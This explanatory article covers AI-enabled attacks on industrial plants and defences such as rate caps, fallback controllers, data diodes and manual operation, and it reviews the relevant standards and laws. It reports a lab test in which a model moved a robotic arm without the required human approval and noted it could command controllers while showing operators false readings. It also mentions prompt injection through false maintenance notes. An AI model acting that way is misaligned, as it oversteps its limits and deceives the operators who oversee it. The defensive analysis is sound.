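The consultancy Booz Allen tested what current AI models can do when defenders leave such paths open. It built a laboratory version of a factory in Virginia with hundreds of computers and industrial devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security, it gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents, and they achieved all eight objectives it set. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The hypothetical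 tank would take about twice as long to overflow after a missed stop.

In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The rules required the models to wait for human approval before any physical action. In another test, a model found that one gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, and noted that it could command the controllers while showing operators false information. A model also identified a protective relay as critical to safety without being told.

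The test is strong evidence that AI can quickly do network and programming work that used to take several specialists days, but weaker evidence that AI can destroy a plant. An attacker who controls an arm can move it, but wrecking a compressor also requires knowing what conditions would destroy it. The models relied largely on default passwords and the devices' normal functions, so a better-protected site would have been harder to enter. Security measures slowed the models, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, chose the objectives, and the article gives no success rate over repeated runs. Human approval made the test safer, but a real attacker could skip that step.

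Help Net Security lists recent attacks with physical effects, including those on US water systems and the UK gas-turbine plant, but none has been publicly attributed to AI. The investigator's suspicion that AI was involved at the Israeli food plant remains unconfirmed. Ginter and colleagues found no public report up to March 2026 of an AI system independently attacking industrial equipment.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted in an earlier analysis that machine learning would make skilled attackers more successful but would not help less skilled ones. The Monterrey intrusion is evidence that it can help less skilled attackers, because the model identified a target that the attacker had overlooked. CSET also expected attackers to train models that generate false sensor readings. Researchers have done this in laboratories, but none of the attacks recorded here is known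 to have used the technique.

AI has probably already reduced the skill needed to find and enter industrial systems, and may be starting to reduce the process knowledge needed to damage them. Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann fears that hacktivists could use AI to learn about control loops from public manuals and drawings. Kaspersky says that engineers now ask public models about their own plants' problems, and suspects that attackers will eventually benefit from that knowledge. But a pump's manual doesn't include details of the plant where it is installed, such as which valves the owner has replaced, where the relief pipe leads or what limit a technician has set on the interlock.

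An AI agent could try to make up for this by experimenting on the plant, as the intruders at the food plant reportedly did. That works best on equipment that responds quickly. In the invented tank, a test that raised the level by 1 m would take nearly 17 minutes, and each failed attempt would give staff another chance to notice the intrusion and switch the pump to manual control.

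## Limiting what false data can make a plant do

The tank's staff may not notice an intrusion in time, so the owner also needs limits that hold when nobody intervenes. The owner can identify these limits by assuming that every sensor reading and AI output is false, then working out what the tank would still be unable to do.

The level still could not rise faster than 1 mm per second, because the pump can deliver no more. Unlike a software interlock, a float switch that cuts the pump's power at 9 m would also guarantee that the liquid stops there, whatever the PLC and the screen show.

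### Working backwards from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, a method that applies this kind of reasoning to a whole plant. The method is based on the premise that a skilled and determined attacker will get into any network they target. As *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) describes, the team analysing the plant assumes that the attacker already has every password, understands the process and can afford the necessary equipment and experts. The team therefore cannot rule out a disaster on the grounds that a firewall would keep the attacker out.

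The method has four phases. In the first, engineers and security staff list events that would cripple the organisation and discard those that nobody could cause through computers. They rate each remaining event as 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and combine the ratings. In an example for an electricity company, the score is

(3A + 3D + 3B + 2I + 2S + C) ÷ 70 × 100%.

A is the area affected, D the duration, B how widely the attack spreads, I the loss of confidence in the restored system, S the danger to people and C the cost. Freeman and colleagues apply this to an accident at a new power plant, where a power interruption disabled the control system and the oil pumps failed to start. The steam turbine ran down without lubrication, which cost $42 million in repairs and lost income. They score the accident 38 out of 70, or 54%.

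These weights would work badly for the tank's owner. An event with the highest danger rating and zeros elsewhere scores only 14%, while a long, widespread power cut that hurts nobody scores at least 43%. Owners can change the weights, but raising the safety weight from 2 to 3 increases the first score only to 20%. A plant that stores flammable liquid should probably treat any event that could kill someone as one of the worst outcomes, whatever its total score.

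In the second phase, the team maps the equipment, suppliers and maintenance work involved in each chosen event. It looks for "unverified trust", meaning anything the plant relies on without checking. At the tank, this might be a contractor's calibration of the level sensor. The map would be very useful to an attacker, so the team has to restrict who can read it.

In the third phase, the team works out what an attacker would need to cause the event. For the tank to overflow, the pump has to keep running after the level passes 8 m, and both the PLC and the interlock have to fail to stop it. The attacker also needs information, such as drawings and control settings. The team records where each item is kept and who can see it.

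In the fourth phase, the team tries to make one of these requirements impossible to meet. Freeman and colleagues call such a measure a protection. In their example, a PLC controls a storage tank's pump, and a separate float switch physically disconnects the pump from its power supply. An attacker then cannot cause an overflow through computers alone, although somebody on site could still jam the float. The switch also needs regular tests, since the one at Buncefield was not working when it was needed.

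Where no protection is practical, the team chooses mitigations, which help staff detect, interrupt or recover from an attack. Before the Ukrainian power cuts of December 2015, one power company found intruders in its office network and tried to remove them. It did not fully succeed, but Freeman and colleagues think that disrupting the intruders may have spared the company from the attack.

The method's main weakness is that it ignores likelihood when choosing events, so an owner could spend a lot of money guarding against an attack that no one will ever attempt. The team considers known threats and the difficulty of each attack only later, when it ranks the possible measures. But nobody can measure the likelihood of a rare attack, and some protections are useful even without one, as a float switch is when a gauge sticks. Protections can also create new dangers, as a power cut-off would on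 a reactor's cooling pump.

### A cap on what the AI can command

Suppose the tank's owner installs an adjustable-speed pump and lets an AI model choose the filling rate every second. A separate device between the model and the pump applies a fixed rule:

q = min(q_AI, q_max).

Here q_AI is the rate the model asks for, and q_max depends on the level reading.

| Level reading | Highest permitted rate | Fastest rise in level |
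|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5 m | 0.05 m³/s | 1 mm/s |
| 7.5 m to 8 m | 0.01 m³/s | 0.2 mm/s |
| 8 m or more | 0 | 0 |

If someone misleads the model into outputting a full-speed command at 7.8 m, the pump runs at a fifth of that speed and stops at 8 m. Filling the empty tank now takes at least 10,000 seconds instead of 8,000. But if the pump fails to stop at 8 m and keeps running at the reduced rate, the liquid takes 5,000 seconds instead of 1,000 to reach the interlock at 9 m.

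The owner can also limit how fast a command changes. If the flow rate can rise by at most 0.001 m³/s each second, the pump takes 50 seconds to reach full speed, which protects the pipes from surges. At this tank, the limit should apply only to increases. If it also applied to decreases, stopping the pump from full speed would take 50 seconds and let in another 1.25 m³, raising the liquid level by 25 mm.

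All of this depends on the level reading. If an attacker freezes it at 7 m, the model and the rule receive the same false value, so the rule permits full speed. Without the interlock, the liquid reaches the rim 3,000 seconds later, as it would with no rule. If the reading is instead 1.5 m too low, the rule doesn't slow the pump until the true level is 9 m, where the interlock should already be stopping it.

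A second cap that ignores the level reading would help. Before each delivery, a worker could measure the level with a dipstick. If it is 3 m, there is room for

50 m² × (8 m − 3 m) = 250 m³,

so the worker sets a mechanical meter on the inlet pipe to cut the pump's power after 250 m³. A frozen level reading has no effect on this meter, and an error of 1% in the meter changes the final level by only 5 cm. The cap still fails if the worker copies the starting level from the screen instead of using the dipstick.

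### A simpler controller in reserve

Fixed caps are harder to write when the safe value of one command depends on many others. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses a second controller instead. A complex controller normally runs the process. A switch monitors the process and hands control to a simple, thoroughly verified controller before the process reaches a state that the simple controller couldn't keep safe. Engineers don't have to prove that the complex controller is safe, so the design is attractive when that controller is a neural network. The Boeing 777 airliner has a similar arrangement, with a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

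The switch has to allow for the time the handover takes. At the tank, it has to act while

h + r × (t_c + t_s) < 9 m,

where h is the level, r the rate of rise, t_c the time between checks and t_s the time the pump needs to stop. If the switch checks every 10 seconds and the pump takes up to 60 seconds to stop, the level can rise another 70 mm, so the handover must happen below 8.93 m. The tank is forgiving, because the level stops rising once the pump does. A chemical reactor may go on heating itself, so the switch might have to act while the temperature still looks normal.

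This switch responds to the state of the process, so an attacker cannot prevent the handover just by making the model confident in a wrong answer, but could prevent it by falsifying the measured state. If the level reading were 1.5 m too low, the switch would not act until the true level was 10.43 m, which is above the rim. The switch therefore needs its own sensor, preferably of a different physical type. An attacker could also force needless handovers, but at the tank these would only slow deliveries. An engineer should check what caused a handover before the AI model takes over again.

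CISA and its partner agencies recommend a similar fallback in their joint guidance. They advise owners to set thresholds at which an AI-enabled process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to add the AI system's failures to their existing safety procedures. The conventional controller still needs maintenance while the AI runs the process. If a plant changes its pumps during five years of running on AI, the controller's old settings may no longer be safe.

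### One-way transfer and restricted write access

A model that only predicts when equipment will need maintenance has to receive readings from the plant, but it doesn't have to send anything back. The joint guidance therefore favors designs that push data out of the OT network and give the AI system no lasting connection into it. The strictest version is a data diode, a hardware link with a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder in the office network cannot send a command through it, even with the right password.

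The tank's owner could send level and flow readings through a diode to a model in the office. If the model recommended a repair, an employee would telephone the plant. An AI model in the office or the cloud cannot run the pump, because the diode lets no commands into the plant. An owner who adds a return path for commands loses most of the protection.

A data diode does not check whether the outgoing data are true, so a spoofed level sensor would still feed the model false readings. Malware can also still enter the plant through contractors' laptops or USB sticks, which spread Stuxnet.

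Many devices in a plant obey any command that reaches them. *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes CISA's interviews about this problem with plant owners and operators in five sectors. Older industrial protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages, do not check who sent a command or whether someone changed it on the way. Secure versions have existed since the early 2000s, but upgrading a component to use them can cost as much as the component did. Many operators also assumed they would have to encrypt all traffic, which would make faults harder to trace. Signing the messages is enough to stop forged commands, and the messages stay readable.

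Signatures do not restrict what an authorised sender may ask for. At the tank, the owner could let an AI agent change the filling rate within the table's limits but deny it access to the stopping level. A false maintenance note could not then make the agent raise that level from 8 m to 9.5 m. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for training and testing AI agents. They tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. An owner should therefore enforce the restriction in the PLC or the network rather than in the agent's prompt, where it is easier to get around.

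### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation is the last fallback, and several recoveries have depended on it. In the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015, attackers opened circuit breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring electricity within hours, although the companies worked with reduced automation for months. During the 2026 campaign against US water systems, workers in Braham restarted their pump within a couple of hours.

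Manual operation is harder in larger and more automated plants. The Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro ran some of its plants manually after a ransomware attack in March 2019, but parts of the company were still producing less than normal a week later. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. The figure comes from a report by an industry coalition that wants more spending on OT security. It is also based on respondents' estimates, not tests, and some of the other 85% may be able to keep their most important equipment running.

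Operating the tank manually would require a worker with a dipstick and a switch that cuts the pump's power directly. If the worker measures every 10 minutes, the level can rise 0.6 m between measurements, so the worker must stop the pump at the first measurement above 7.4 m. Doing this for 48 hours takes four 12-hour shifts. The owner can find out in advance whether enough people know the procedure by running one delivery a month this way.

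Practice also protects against a gradual loss of skill. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment without it. They recommend training people to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. Staff at Natanz, for example, might have heard the centrifuges slowing down.

### When human approval helps

The joint guidance advises owners to limit AI control of equipment without a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decision). It argues that people who take part supply context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. It also says when AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

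Human approval works only if the process leaves time for it. An operator can check one proposed stopping level per delivery, but not a new pump speed every second. A sensible approach is for people to approve limits within which the AI chooses commands. Time may also be short once something has gone wrong. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

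An operator also needs information that the attacker has not falsified. If the attacker has frozen the displayed tank level at 7 m, a model's proposal to keep pumping looks reasonable, and even a careful operator would approve it. Checking the level at the tank with a dipstick would add more safety than requiring approval from a second person who sees the same display.

### What the joint guidance says about language models

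The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Their advice is not a ban and concerns safety decisions, so it doesn't rule out using a language model to draft maintenance reports.

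For other uses, owners should first check whether an established technology would do the job, according to the guidance. The NSA (2025) summarises this as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance includes a fictional example of a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. The worst error in the example is replacing equipment too early. This somewhat understates the danger, because such a model could also miss a failing part.

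Owners should test a model away from the live plant before they rely on it. They should also ask suppliers what AI a product contains, whether it works without a constant internet connection and whether the owner can switch the AI off. Being able to switch it off matters because some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a plant can acquire a model that nobody chose to use.

The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate for an AI system. It states that current international AI standards mostly concern IT.

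### What is binding, and from when

Two EU laws will impose duties on manufacturers. The main industrial standards bind a company only where a law, regulator or contract requires it to follow them.

| Standard or law | Whom it binds | From when | Most relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443, on the security of industrial control systems | Owners, installers and suppliers, where adopted | No common date | Divide networks into zones and control access to them |
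| IEC 61511, on safety instrumented systems in process plants | Plant owners and designers, where adopted | No common date; the second edition appeared in 2016 | Assess the security risks to the safety system and design it to withstand them |
| ISO 10218, on industrial robots | Robot makers and installers, where adopted | No common date; the new edition appeared in 2025 | Address cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety |
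| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery sold in the EU | 20 January 2027 | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties | Protect data, commands and programs from unauthorised changes |

IEC 62443 requires systems to validate the inputs they use for control. Validation can reject a reading of 14 m from a 10 m tank, but it would accept a false reading of 6.5 m when the true level is 8 m. Similarly, a signed reading meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement for protected data even if radio waves falsified the measurement before the sensor signed it.

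The Machinery Regulation comes closest to limiting AI controllers directly. Machinery that operates with some autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether this assessment requirement covers a model that stops learning before the machine is sold. Both EU laws mainly concern new products, so an old tank with an old PLC can stay as it is unless somebody modifies it substantially.

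In the United States, NIST's guide to OT security is advice for private companies, and the 2026 revision is still a draft. The draft reorganises the guide around NIST's general cybersecurity framework and adds advice on zero trust, which means checking every user and device continually instead of trusting those already inside the network. NIST had earlier proposed adding advice on AI, which isn't in the list of changes in its September announcement, though the draft may still contain some.

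None of these standards and laws explicitly requires an owner to show that a plant stays safe when all its readings and AI outputs are false at once. An owner can assess the network under IEC 62443, assess the interlock under IEC 61511, and buy a certified robot without anyone examining how a single false reading would affect all three together. The standards and laws also don't set a minimum time that a plant must be able to run by hand.

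Reporting rules could also miss some of these failures. The practices of October 2026 define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, including unauthorised movement of physical equipment. But according to the National Law Review, they treat actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed. If a false maintenance note made an agent overfill the tank, the overflow would count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, not a control incident.
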